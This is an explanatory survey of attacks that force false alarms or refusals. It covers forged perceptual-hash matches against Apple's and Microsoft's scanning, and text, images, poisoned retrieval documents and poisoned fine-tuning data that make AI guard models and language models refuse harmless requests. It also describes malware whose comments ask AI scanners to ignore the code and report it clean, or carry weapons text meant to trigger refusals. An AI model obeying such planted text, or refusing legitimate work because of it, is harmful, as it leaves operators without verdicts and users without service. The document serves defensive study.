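A stricter threshold would help more with PDQ than with PhotoDNA. When Prokos and colleagues pushed PDQ forgeries to distances well below 90, the images became visibly noisy, whereas a PhotoDNA forgery that reached a distance of 342 was only slightly degraded. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) then removed most of the remaining difficulty of forging PhotoDNA matches. It gives a mathematical description of a function that produces the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, and shows that this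 function is made of simple linear pieces. With that description, the researchers could calculate directly how to change an image and produce exact matches, which no threshold can exclude.

| Hash | Study | What counted as a match | Success | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | Struppek and colleagues | all 96 bits equal | 90.81% of 10,000 images | 1,190 steps on average |
| PDQ | Prokos and colleagues | at most 90 of 256 bits differ | 30 of 30 image pairs | about 3 hours |
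| PhotoDNA | Prokos and colleagues | distance of at most 1,800 | 17 of 30 pairs in the main results, 25 to 27 of 30 in a comparison of variants | about 4 hours |
| PhotoDNA | Deryck and colleagues | identical codes | close to 100% | seconds or minutes on a laptop |

Prokos and colleagues also describe an attacker who alters an illegal image until its code matches that of a harmless picture, then gets the altered image added to the list. Anyone who shares the harmless picture then sets off an alarm, even though nobody has tampered with it. An attacker could use this to frame a person known to have the picture, or to find and suppress everyone who circulates a particular political image. As in the training-data attacks of Huang and colleagues, the attacker changes the monitor rather than the item it checks. None of these studies tested whether the organisations that maintain the lists would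 accept such an image.

### Why tolerance of small edits helps the forger

With a good cryptographic hash of $n$ bits, an attacker can do no better than guess, because the output doesn't show whether an input is close to one that works. Matching a chosen code takes about $2^n$ attempts, which for 96 bits is roughly $8 \times 10^{28}$.

A perceptual hash has to give similar images nearby codes, which lets an attacker do better than guessing. After each small edit, the attacker can check whether the image's code has moved closer to the target's and keep the edit if it has. The attacks on NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA all use some version of this method.

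Cryptographers also require that nobody be able to find a second input with the same code as a given one. A perceptual hash is designed to fail this test, since a recompressed copy of a photo should have the same code as the original. Designers can at most aim to ensure that images that look different to people never match.

Perfect tolerance of tiny edits is also impossible. A long series of tiny edits can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a kitten. If no tiny edit changed the code, the dog and the kitten would have the same code, and so would every other image. Some images must therefore lie at a boundary where a tiny edit does change the code. Accepting near matches moves these boundaries but doesn't remove them.

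These arguments rule out cryptographic security, but they don't prove that every perceptual hash must let an attacker match two images that look nothing alike. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hash that is just an 8-by-8-pixel thumbnail. Images that match under this hash would at least have to look alike when shrunk. The article leaves open whether a practical hash could avoid the problem. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a perceptual hash, aiming to certify its robustness.

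### Accidental matches among faces

Two ordinary photos can also share a code by chance. Among $k$ images there are about $k^2/2$ pairs, and if the codes were random $n$-bit strings, each pair would match with probability $2^{-n}$. The first collision should therefore appear at around $k = 2^{n/2}$ images. For a 96-bit code, that is $2^{48}$, or about 281 trillion images.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), ran NeuralHash on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces. They found two different-looking photos with identical codes after about 70,000 images, or $2^{16.1}$. A random $n$-bit code would be expected to produce a match after about $2^{n/2}$ images, so on faces NeuralHash's 96-bit code behaves roughly like a 32-bit one.

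When the first collision appears depends a lot on luck, so counting all the collisions gives a more reliable estimate. About 20.5 billion pairs produced 12 collisions, or one in 1.7 billion, about $2^{-30.7}$. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate 30.7 bits for ordinary faces, and between 26.0 and 31.9 bits for faces with various kinds of blurring.

The loss comes from what faces have in common. Random bits would each be 1 about half the time, but on faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. This imbalance would only reduce the expected number of images needed for a collision from $2^{48}$ to $2^{43.5}$, so most of the loss must come from bits that tend to change together. An equally large set of images without people produced no collisions, but collisions do occur outside sets of faces. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two in ImageNet,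 which has more than a million images, even though Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe theirs as the first natural collisions.

They found similar problems with PhotoDNA, using a different distance measure from Prokos and colleagues. With a threshold of 150, one pair of unlike faces matched and the hash missed about a quarter of near-identical pairs. Raising the threshold to 175 reduced the misses to 18%, but 32 unlike pairs matched. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results, and the results for Microsoft's PhotoDNA hold for the version now in use.

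Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate a NeuralHash false positive rate of 5.46% for 100 million faces. Their rate is the share of images that would match at least one other image in the set, so it grows with the size of the set. It is not the share of innocent photos a scanner would flag, because a scanner compares each photo only with the list.

For the same reason, accidental collisions are of little use for framing someone. The 70,000 photos form about 2.5 billion pairs but only 70,000 comparisons with any one listed code. At odds of one in 1.7 billion, an attacker would need about 1.7 billion face photos to match a chosen code by luck, about 25,000 times as many as it took to find the first collision. Unlike luck, deliberate forgery doesn't require a huge photo collection, and it lets the attacker choose which photo matches.

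### Testing Apple's safeguards against a forger

Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion per year. It relied on a secret list, a required number of matches, a second hash on its servers and human review, and a forger has to get past all four.

Keeping the list secret is the weakest of these defenses. An attacker needs at least one listed code as a target, and Apple encrypted the list. But anyone who already has known illegal images can compute their codes, some of which will probably be on the list. Secrecy therefore stops pranksters more reliably than it stops criminals or corrupt insiders.

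Requiring 30 matches guards very well against accidental ones. Suppose the list has a million codes and someone has 10,000 photos of faces. At one match per 1.7 billion comparisons, they can expect about 6 accidental matches, and their chance of reaching 30 is roughly one in a trillion. This assumes that matches are independent and that celebrity portraits are a fair guide to both the person's photos and the list. Those assumptions may be wrong. Sarah Jamie Lewis, quoted in the roundup, pointed out that a burst of shots of the same scene might all match together. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, adds that Apple revealed little about the 100.5 million photos it used for testing.

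A 30-match requirement makes accidental flags extremely unlikely, but it only multiplies a forger's work by about 30, because the forger can test each image in advance and discard the failures. At Struppek and colleagues' success rate, 33 attempts would yield about 30 matches. With Deryck and colleagues' method, making 30 PhotoDNA forgeries might take an afternoon.

Delivering the images is a bigger obstacle than the computing time needed to make them. Apple planned to scan only iCloud Photos, so all 30 images would have to end up in the target's photo library. Sending them in a message would not be enough by itself, although readers of the roundup noted that WhatsApp can save received pictures to the library automatically. One website displayed a series of kitten pictures that all had the same code as a picture of a dog. It is unclear whether Apple would have counted such images separately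 or whether the attacker would need 30 different listed codes.

#### The second hash

Once an account had enough matches, Apple's servers would compare small copies of the matching photos with the list again, using a second perceptual hash. Educated Guesswork quotes Apple describing this hash as independent of the first. Apple kept the second hash's design secret and told reporters that this hash would catch forged NeuralHash matches before they reached a human reviewer.

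A secret second hash is probably the best technical safeguard for as long as it stays secret. Forgers make progress by measuring how close they are to the target. They cannot do this with the second hash, because it runs only on Apple's servers and users do not find out whether the system has flagged them. An experiment by Prokos and colleagues suggests that imitating a hash is a poor substitute for access to it. They trained a neural network to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then forged matches against the imitation. None of the forgeries worked on the real hashes, even though the network had learned from real outputs, which a forger would not have for a secret hash.

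The second hash must also fail on different images from the first. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second code that is a cryptographic hash of the first. The two codes would look unrelated, but any two images with the same first code would also have the same second code. Two neural networks with similar training might share weaknesses in a less obvious way. Multiplying their error rates would then overstate the protection, as it can with any combination of detectors. Apple could have published how often the same images fool both hashes without revealing much about the design.

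If the second hash became known, an attacker could adjust an image to match both codes. None of these studies measured how often that would work. Matching two codes leaves less freedom than matching one, so the forgeries would probably look worse or fail more often, but there is no reason to think they would be impossible.

Microsoft and NCMEC shared PhotoDNA only under confidentiality agreements, but in 2020 someone extracted a working copy from forensic software, and that copy later appeared online. A hash that never leaves a company's servers should be easier to keep secret. The company could also replace it after a leak, but someone with access to the original illegal images would then have to compute a new code for each one.

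#### Human review

A reviewer who sees a kitten will reject the report, so human review should stop most attempts at framing. It also offers some protection if someone adds other material to the list. 9to5Mac quotes Apple as saying that reviewers would confirm only whether the small copies showed CSAM, so such additions would achieve nothing unless someone also coerced the reviewers.

Reviewers are more likely to make mistakes when a lawful image is hard to judge from a small copy or when they are rushed. An attacker could rush them by adding to their workload. Each flagged account gives them at least 30 images to review, so getting a set of forgeries into 1,000 photo libraries would give them 30,000. The second hash would prevent this if it worked, which is a good reason to run it before images reach the reviewers.

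Review does not help if the attacker's aim is surveillance. Someone with access to a provider's match records could use forged images to find out who shares certain political material, even if reviewers dismiss every match. Prokos and colleagues consider this realistic, and cite the case of two former Twitter employees whom the US charged in 2019 with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia.

### The cost of a false match and the state of scanning proposals

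A provider may suspend an account while it investigates, which can cut the owner off from their email, photos and other data. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Google had flagged a father as a criminal after he photographed his naked toddler for a doctor. Prokos and colleagues cite the case when they note that providers often ban people even after police decide a report was mistaken. The father's photos were new, so they can't have been copies of anything on a list, and nobody had forged them. The case still shows what a false report can do to someone, whatever caused it. None of the studies discussed here documents a real person framed with a forged match.

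Apple cancelled its plan in December 2022, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, and Apple updated it around the end of 2023 without explaining why. The UK and the European Union have both proposed scanning on people's devices. In March 2026, CyberInsider reported that legislators in the EU, the US and elsewhere were still debating mandatory CSAM detection, and that many of the proposals implicitly relied on PhotoDNA or something like it. Microsoft had by then confirmed that at least some of Deryck and colleagues' attacks work on the version of PhotoDNA in use.

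Apple's strongest safeguards would be difficult to carry over to encrypted messaging. Struppek and colleagues point out that a second hash on the server and human review both work only if the provider can read the images, which end-to-end encryption is designed to prevent. Without those checks, a scanner would depend on a hash stored on every phone, where attackers can extract it and test their forgeries in private.

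## Making AI guard models reject harmless requests

Apple's plan had human reviewers check matches before reporting them to the authorities. Guard models often work without reviewers. The system immediately rejects any request the guard labels unsafe, so a forced alarm takes effect before anyone can correct it.

### Why the victim is usually someone else

A guard model reads everything in a request together, including the user's question, any attached image, and text that software adds behind the scenes, such as a saved prompt template or documents from a search. Someone who controls just one of these parts can try to make the guard reject the whole request.

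Attackers rarely benefit from having their own requests rejected, although malware authors sometimes want an AI scanner to refuse to read a file. The victim is usually someone else whose request contains something the attacker planted. Shi and colleagues suggest that a company might use the attack to make a rival's product keep rejecting ordinary photos. If the operator sends flagged requests to human reviewers instead of rejecting them, the same attack can flood the review queue.

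Someone who plants an image or a sentence in other people's requests doesn't know what text will surround it, so one alteration has to work with many requests. This makes the attack harder in one way than writing a jailbreak, where the attacker controls the whole prompt. It is easier in another way, because it only has to make the guard reject the request, whereas a jailbreak has to get past the guard and still produce a useful answer.

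An AI system can also reject a request without a guard, because developers train the main model to refuse harmful requests. Users often can't tell whether the guard or the model rejected their request. A guard's block replaces the model's answer, so researchers can distinguish the two, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* counts them separately. Some of the attacks below target a guard, and others target the model's own refusals.

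Models refuse some harmless requests even without an attacker. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to safety training, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. Those requests also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to associate these with refusing too. It may then refuse a harmless request that contains the same phrases. A guard trained on labelled examples could learn similar associations.

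### Text planted in a prompt

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested four kinds of attacker:

- White-box: the attacker can plant text in a user's prompt template and has the guard's learned parameters.
- Black-box: the attacker can plant text but can only send requests to the system and read the replies.
- Poisoned fine-tuning: the attacker can add examples to the data used to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small dataset.
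- Poisoned fine-tuning with a backdoor: the attacker teaches the model to refuse whenever a certain phrase appears, and also plants that phrase in users' requests.

Their harmless requests covered general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, the open chat model Vicuna, and two OpenAI models that have powered ChatGPT.

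In white-box attacks, planted text made only of English words and averaging 30 characters caused Llama Guard 3 to block 97.4% of harmless requests when added at the end. Banning a list of toxic words from the planted text increased its length to about 49 characters, but the success rate was still 97.6%. The rate fell to between 82% and 84% when the text was inserted at a random point in the request. Short requests were easier to block than long ones, perhaps because the planted text makes up more of what the guard reads.

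Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to force into rejecting harmless requests. The attack's average success rate across the seven settings Zhang and colleagues tried rose from 76% on the original version to 93% on Llama Guard 3.

| Target | White-box, text at end | Black-box, text at end | Poisoned fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | not reported | not reported |
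| GPT-3.5 | not possible | 52.7% | 57.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | not possible | 15.5% | 2.3% | 12.5% |

According to the paper's introduction, 20 poisoned examples made ChatGPT refuse 78% of requests. That figure is for GPT-3.5, and the attacker also had to insert a trigger phrase into each request. Without the phrase, 10 poisoned examples caused refusals 57% of the time. Both versions of the attack were much less effective against GPT-4o.

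Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons before it answers. This is doubtful, since GPT-4o doesn't normally reason at length before replying. Its size or different safety training could explain the result just as well. Text built for Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, to reject 66% of requests, but caused GPT-4o to reject only 0.7%.

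The attacker also needs a way to insert text into the victim's prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploiting software vulnerabilities, getting the user to download a malicious template, or using an insider at the company. Someone who can rewrite files on a victim's computer could do more harm than blocking chatbot requests, though blocked requests are less conspicuous than a crashing program. The victim can end the attack by inspecting the template and removing the inserted text.

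All of these models are old. Developers test newer guards for false alarms, but often on requests that nobody has tampered with. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), for example, uses XSTest, a set of harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. *WARD* (2026) compares guards on 7,605 harmless steps taken by an AI agent browsing websites. The guards flagged between 0.25% and 13% of the steps, and the one with the most false alarms reduced the agent's performance by about 8%. Such tests measure how much trouble a guard causes in normal use, not when someone is attacking it. Llama Guard 3 allowed the harmless requests in Zhang and colleagues' tests until they added the planted text.

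### Images that a guard mistakes for unsafe ones

Planting an image is easier than altering someone's software, because people voluntarily download and use pictures. Shi and colleagues altered 200 everyday photos, changing each pixel by at most 8 or 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. They then submitted the photos to four image guards together with three kinds of text: text used while altering the photos, ten new generic questions, and ten new requests written for each photo, such as asking for an edit.

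These are the results for photos from one of the two collections, with the larger pixel limit:

| Guard | Text used during the attack | New generic questions | New requests about the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.9% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 98.2% | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 97.1% | 82.3% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 95.3% | 71.2% | 75.6% |

The last column is closest to real use. Shi and colleagues summarise their success rate as 78 to 84%, but the full range for such requests, across both collections and both pixel limits, is 70 to 86%.

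The attack works with unfamiliar text because guards tend to reject a request when either the image or the text looks clearly unsafe, so the text makes little difference once the guard treats the image as forbidden. A guard turns each image into a long list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar numbers. Forbidden images vary a great deal, but in Llama Guard 3 Vision their numbers fall in a different region from those of everyday photos. If an attacker changes a photo so that its numbers move into the region for forbidden images, the guard treats the photo as forbidden even though a person sees nothing wrong with it.

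Several results support this explanation. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 75 to 78% of the altered photos when they came with no text. An earlier method, which tuned the image to a fixed set of prompts, succeeded 96.5% of the time with those prompts but only 68.7% with new requests. Shi and colleagues succeeded 38% of the time when they moved a photo towards a single forbidden image, and 82% of the time when they used 50. With only one image as a guide, the photo probably picked up peculiarities of that image instead of what forbidden images have in common.

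The attack assumes full access to the guard, which is realistic only if the developer has published the guard. Photos altered to fool one guard almost never fooled another, probably because different guards turn images into numbers in different ways. An operator with a private guard is therefore much safer from this method. But poor transfer between guards could also help an attacker who runs a competing service, since the planted photos would disrupt the rival's guard without affecting the attacker's own.

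### Choosing the category of a false report

Many guards report both whether a request is unsafe and what kind of harm they found. Llama Guard 3 Vision has 13 categories, including violent crimes, privacy and defamation. Shi and colleagues picked a category in advance and tried to make guards put harmless photos in it. They used only forbidden images from that category as a guide.

| Guard | Chosen category | Photos placed in that category |
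|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | violent crimes | 80.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | sex-related crimes | 79.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | violence, harm or cruelty | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-Guard | sexual content | 77.3% |

These rates are only one to five percentage points below those for forcing any alarm with the larger pixel limit, so an attacker who can make the guard flag a photo can also choose between these categories with little extra difficulty.

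Each success lets the attacker choose which category of alarm the model raises for that photo, rather than just force some alarm. The attacker still can't choose a output freely, only among alarms, and the experiment covers just two of Llama Guard 3 Vision's 13 categories. Some of the others could be much harder to reach. Defamation, for instance, depends on a false statement about someone, which has no obvious visual form. The experiment also doesn't show how many categories an attacker could reach with the same photo, so it's unclear how close this comes to full control.

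The category matters most when an operator's response depends on the kind of harm. A label for sex-related crimes might lead to a suspended account, while another label would lead only to an error message. An attacker could use the same method to frame someone, as with forged hash matches.

### Documents that make a retrieval system refuse

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents before answering and give the most relevant ones to the language model along with the question. If the collection includes public wikis or forums, an attacker can add a document that makes the model refuse. The refusal comes from the model's own safety training, so the attack works even without a separate guard.

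*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single planted document could make a system refuse a particular question. Its documents were easy to detect, and it left open whether anyone could make natural-looking ones that contained no instructions. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted text that models are trained to refuse. With one planted text per question, they blocked 79% of targeted questions on GPT-4 in one collection and about 25% in two others.

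Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, found that these earlier attacks have largely stopped working on newer models. Their own attack uses documents that present the subject of the question as risky to discuss, so the model refuses by applying its usual safety rules, even though the documents contain no instructions to refuse. They built the documents using a model they could access, then tested them on other systems they hadn't used during development.

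The experiments used nine language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 200 questions from each of three standard collections. The success rate ranged from 46% to 94.5%. The table below gives results for Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The filter in the last column is an early version of Meta's Prompt Guard, which screened new documents for planted instructions.

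| Planted document | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method from *Machine Against the RAG* | 63.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| Method from Suo and colleagues | 74.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to refuse, inside a safety warning | 40.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 61.6% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

The earlier methods declined even though retrieval worked. The system found Suo and colleagues' documents for 94% of the questions, but GPT-5.2 usually answered anyway. For Li, Wang and colleagues, the main obstacle was getting their documents retrieved. Assuming the planted documents caused all the refusals, GPT-5.2 refused in roughly 93 to 97% of the cases where the search returned one. Better search can therefore help the attacker. Adding a second model to re-rank the search results raised the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 76% to as much as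 90%.

The experiment may overstate the attack's success. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if the model said it was unable to answer, even if it gave no safety reason, so some successes might be cases where the planted document displaced useful evidence. However, they excluded questions that a model could not answer before the attack, and the attack remained largely effective when they made sure that all the documents containing the answer were present. For GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the published percentages fit a total of only 65 questions, so the 94.5% success rate there is less certain than it looks.

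#### Why the documents work on many models

Documents built against one model caused the others to block between 42% and 85% of questions. Those built against Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, worked on GPT-5.2 83% of the time, slightly more often than on Llama 3 8B itself. By contrast, Shi and colleagues' photos rarely worked on a second guard, and Zhang and colleagues' text almost never worked on GPT-4o.

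Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to similar safety training. Developers train models to be cautious about many of the same subjects, such as physical harm, social bias and breaking confidentiality rules. A document that makes one model treat a question as dangerous can therefore do the same to another, even if their internal structures differ. Unlike the altered photos, which depend on details of a particular guard, these documents depend on what their words mean.

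Another explanation is that capable models treat what they read as true. If a credible document states that a subject is restricted, a model might decline to discuss it for that reason, whatever its safety training. Both explanations could be correct, and a comparison with models that have had no safety training would help to separate the two effects. Developers could reduce the first effect by changing how models learn to refuse, but reducing the second would require models to treat retrieved documents more sceptically.

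### Training a filter to block legitimate messages

An attacker who can influence training data doesn't need to plant anything in the victim's later requests. This kind of attack is much older than AI guard models. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned from users' email. It assumed that the attacker could send messages to the victim and that the filter would train on them, correctly labeled as spam.

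SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate emails that do. Suppose there are 5,000 emails of each kind, and "meeting" appears in 5 spam emails and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which suggests legitimate email. If the attacker sends 101 spam emails that all contain the word, increasing the training data by about 1%, the word's score rises to about 0.68, which suggests spam.

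One email can contain thousands of words, so the attacker can do this to much of the language at once. With control of 1% of the training messages, Nelson and colleagues caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate email. Although the attack needed few messages, their enormous length made it less discreet. At 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training data combined.

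A narrower version of the attack blocked one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails to a set of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the words in each target email, which changed the classification of 60% of the targets. They tested only 20 targets, so this figure is approximate.

The broad attack can also cause users to see spam, because those who keep losing legitimate email may turn off the filter or search through the spam folder. The narrow attack gives them less reason to suspect anything.

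Huang and colleagues' attack on Rapid Response made a retrained classifier flag harmless queries on chosen subjects. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) used a similar attack to make language models themselves refuse harmless questions about men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers. When poisoned examples made up 12% of the fine-tuning data, four older models refused 88 to 91% of questions on the chosen subjects and only about 2% of questions on others. With 2% poisoned data, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% of the targeted questions.

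These refusals can discriminate against particular groups. In a medical chatbot, poisoning 1% of the data created a 23-percentage-point gap in the rate of helpful answers between a targeted ethnic group and others. Filters that check a model's output for harmful content don't catch this, because a polite refusal contains nothing harmful.

### Defences and their cost in misses

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences designed for jailbreaks. One randomly changes parts of the request to disrupt the planted text, and the other adds protective text. An operator would have been better off with neither. With either defence, the attack still worked at least 40% of the time, and the guard caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests. It also flagged more than 10% of harmless requests that nobody had attacked.

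Shi and colleagues tested whether ordinary image processing, which many services already apply, weakens the attack. With the smaller pixel limit, the attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded 78% of the time without processing, 71% after JPEG compression, 67% after blurring and 61% after smoothing. They did not measure whether the processing also made the guard miss forbidden images. These rates may understate the risk, because an attacker who expected the processing could plan for it.

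Defences against planted documents had mixed results on GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Removing documents that seem to contain instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Checking that documents are relevant to the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
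| Checking whether a refusal was justified | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Screening new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screening new documents with a fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

No defence worked well on all three collections, and some made the attack slightly more successful. A filter can remove a genuine document and leave the planted one, which gives the model less reason to answer. Checking refusals did little because the planted document supplies a believable justification. The comparison measures only how often the attack succeeds, so it doesn't show how many genuine documents or justified refusals an operator would lose.

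Nelson and colleagues had better results with poisoned email. Their first defence trained a small filter with and without each new message and discarded messages that made it much less accurate. In a small test, it caught every message from the broad attack and discarded none of 120 ordinary spam emails. But it couldn't identify messages from the narrow attack, because they affect how one future email is classified and have little effect on the rest. The defence would probably have the same problem with Al Mamun and colleagues' attack, which doesn't affect most subjects.

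Their second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to fit the poisoned scores. The filter then stopped labelling legitimate email as spam. But even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training data, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort through it themselves.

If Zhang and colleagues are right that reasoning protects a model from planted text, operators might prefer guards that reason before they decide, but planted text can also keep these guards reasoning for too long. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), it made them produce 13 to 63 times as much text as usual and made some complete systems up to 148 times slower. Text built against one open model worked on eight others. When a guard runs out of time, the operator must either block the request, which denies service to a legitimate user, or let it through, which gives an attacker a way past the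 guard.

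## Malware that makes AI scanners refuse to read it

In June 2026, attackers put text about biological and nuclear weapons at the top of their malware, apparently hoping that AI scanners would refuse to read any further. When an AI model refuses to read a file, its operator is left without a verdict on that file, just as when a guard runs out of time.

### The Hades packages

Python programmers download packages of ready-made code from a public site, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Some teams use a language model to check new packages for malware, because models can often work out what deliberately scrambled code does.

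On 7 June 2026, the security company Socket reported 37 malicious files in 19 PyPI packages. It reported 23 more the next day, according to SC Media. The malware belonged to the Shai-Hulud family, which steals passwords, access tokens and keys from developers' machines and uses them to spread. This variant was named Hades after the mythological labels on the online repositories where it stored stolen data. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* lists six established biology packages in the second batch, including ensmallen, gpsea and pyphetools. The rest included imitations of popular AI tools and misspellings such as "rsquests" for "requests".

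The main malware file began with a long comment, which had no effect on the victim's machine because computers skip comments when they run a program. Socket found that the comment contained fake system instructions and content likely to trigger an AI provider's safety rules. According to SC Media, the comment included instructions for an AI model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons.

StepSecurity, another security company, reported instead that the text was an instruction to the model to ignore the code below it and report the package as clean. ESET's *GuardBreaker* mentions both accounts without reconciling them. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* lists two variants of the file, so the companies may have read different ones. A single block of text may also have contained both tricks.

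There is no public evidence that the text got a Hades package past a working scanner. Socket says only that the text can cause refusals in "weak pipelines". OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, says the text causes scanners to skip the file, but names no scanner. Socket's AI scanner analysed one package from the second batch, but that package didn't contain the file with the comment. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that the chat paused when one person gave the file to Anthropic's Fable model, but calls this test "by no means scientific".

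The best available test is in Cohen's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (2026). He gave several models a related Shai-Hulud file from npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. Claude's safety layer blocked the analysis in every mode he tried. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but its API, the interface through which other software calls the model, blocked the response. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on his own machine read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. Cohen tested only one file, and providers adjust their safety layers often, so the results are better evidence of how scanners can fail than of which model to buy.

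### How an alarm becomes a miss

The refusals came from a separate safety layer around the model, not from the model mistaking the file for a safe one. Cohen watched blocked responses as they formed and saw the model start to describe the suspicious code before the safety layer deleted its answer. Consistent with this, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised inert planted text, including text about weapons, as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests.

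There are two classifiers here, one that judges whether a conversation involves something like weapons and another that judges whether a file is malware. The attacker deliberately triggers an alarm in the first. If the surrounding software treats the resulting refusal as the end of the job, the second misses the malware.

This is much easier than altering a photo to fool a particular guard model. The attacker doesn't need access to the safety layer, because anyone can guess that a request for help with a nuclear weapon will set it off. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) argued that attackers will always be able to find text that trips a guardrail without affecting the program. That seems right for any safety layer that reads code comments without considering who wrote them or why.

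An AI scan can thus end in "malicious", "clean" or "no verdict". Most package pipelines have only two actions, install and block, so someone has to decide what happens after "no verdict". A system fails open if it lets a file through when a check doesn't finish, and fails closed if it blocks the file. The system can also pass the file to another tool.

| Scanner's outcome | Package | If "no verdict" means pass | If "no verdict" means block | If "no verdict" means handover |
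|---|---|---|---|---|
| malicious | any | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| clean | any | installed | installed | installed |
| no verdict | malware | installed (forced miss) | blocked | second tool decides |
| no verdict | harmless | installed | blocked (forced alarm) | second tool decides |

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this choice. Suppose that planted text makes a scanner refuse 90% of the time. When the scanner does answer, it misses 10% of malware and flags 2% of harmless packages. A second tool, which planted text doesn't affect, misses 20% of malware and flags 5% of harmless packages. For packages that contain the text, the results would be:

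| "No verdict" means | Malware installed | Harmless packages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| pass | 91% | 0.2% |
| block | 1% | 90.2% |
| handover | 19% | 4.7% |

Failing closed works very well against someone who plants the text in their own malware. But it lets a different attacker block other people's software, for example by contributing a test file containing the text to a popular open-source project. Every company that fails closed would then reject the project's next release. The maintainers would probably notice a paragraph about nuclear weapons in a short file, but could easily miss it in a large data file. Failing closed would also block some packages with no attacker involved, such as collections of harmful prompts for testing AI models.

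Handing the file to a second tool is the best default because it limits both errors to roughly those of that tool, but it takes time. If a person does the second check, an attacker can flood the review queue by publishing many files that cause refusals, much as Stick flooded network analysts. An automated check in between, such as running the package in a sandbox (an isolated environment), would leave fewer files for people to read.

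Attackers can also prevent a verdict without causing a refusal. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a compromised package, ai-sdk-ollama, with a 4.5-megabyte malicious file, far more than many models can read at once, and notes that detectors often skip such files. ESET mentions an npm package that repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times for the same purpose. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes malware for Apple computers that tried to make AI analysis tools show errors. A pipeline that checks only for refusals would miss all three, so the rule has to cover every case in which the scan doesn't finish.

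The weapons trick has also spread beyond Hades. In September 2026, ESET reported that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had put a request for nuclear weapons guidance in a script it used against a target in Ukraine. ESET infers that the group expected the target to have an AI scanner, but doesn't report that any scanner refused to read the script.

### The test string that stopped Claude

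Before Hades, attackers could stop Claude with a single string of characters. Anthropic had published the string so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal without writing a prompt that broke the rules. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get the string into text Claude read could also trigger a refusal. If an application stored the conversation and sent it back to Claude with each new message, Claude kept refusing until someone removed the string.

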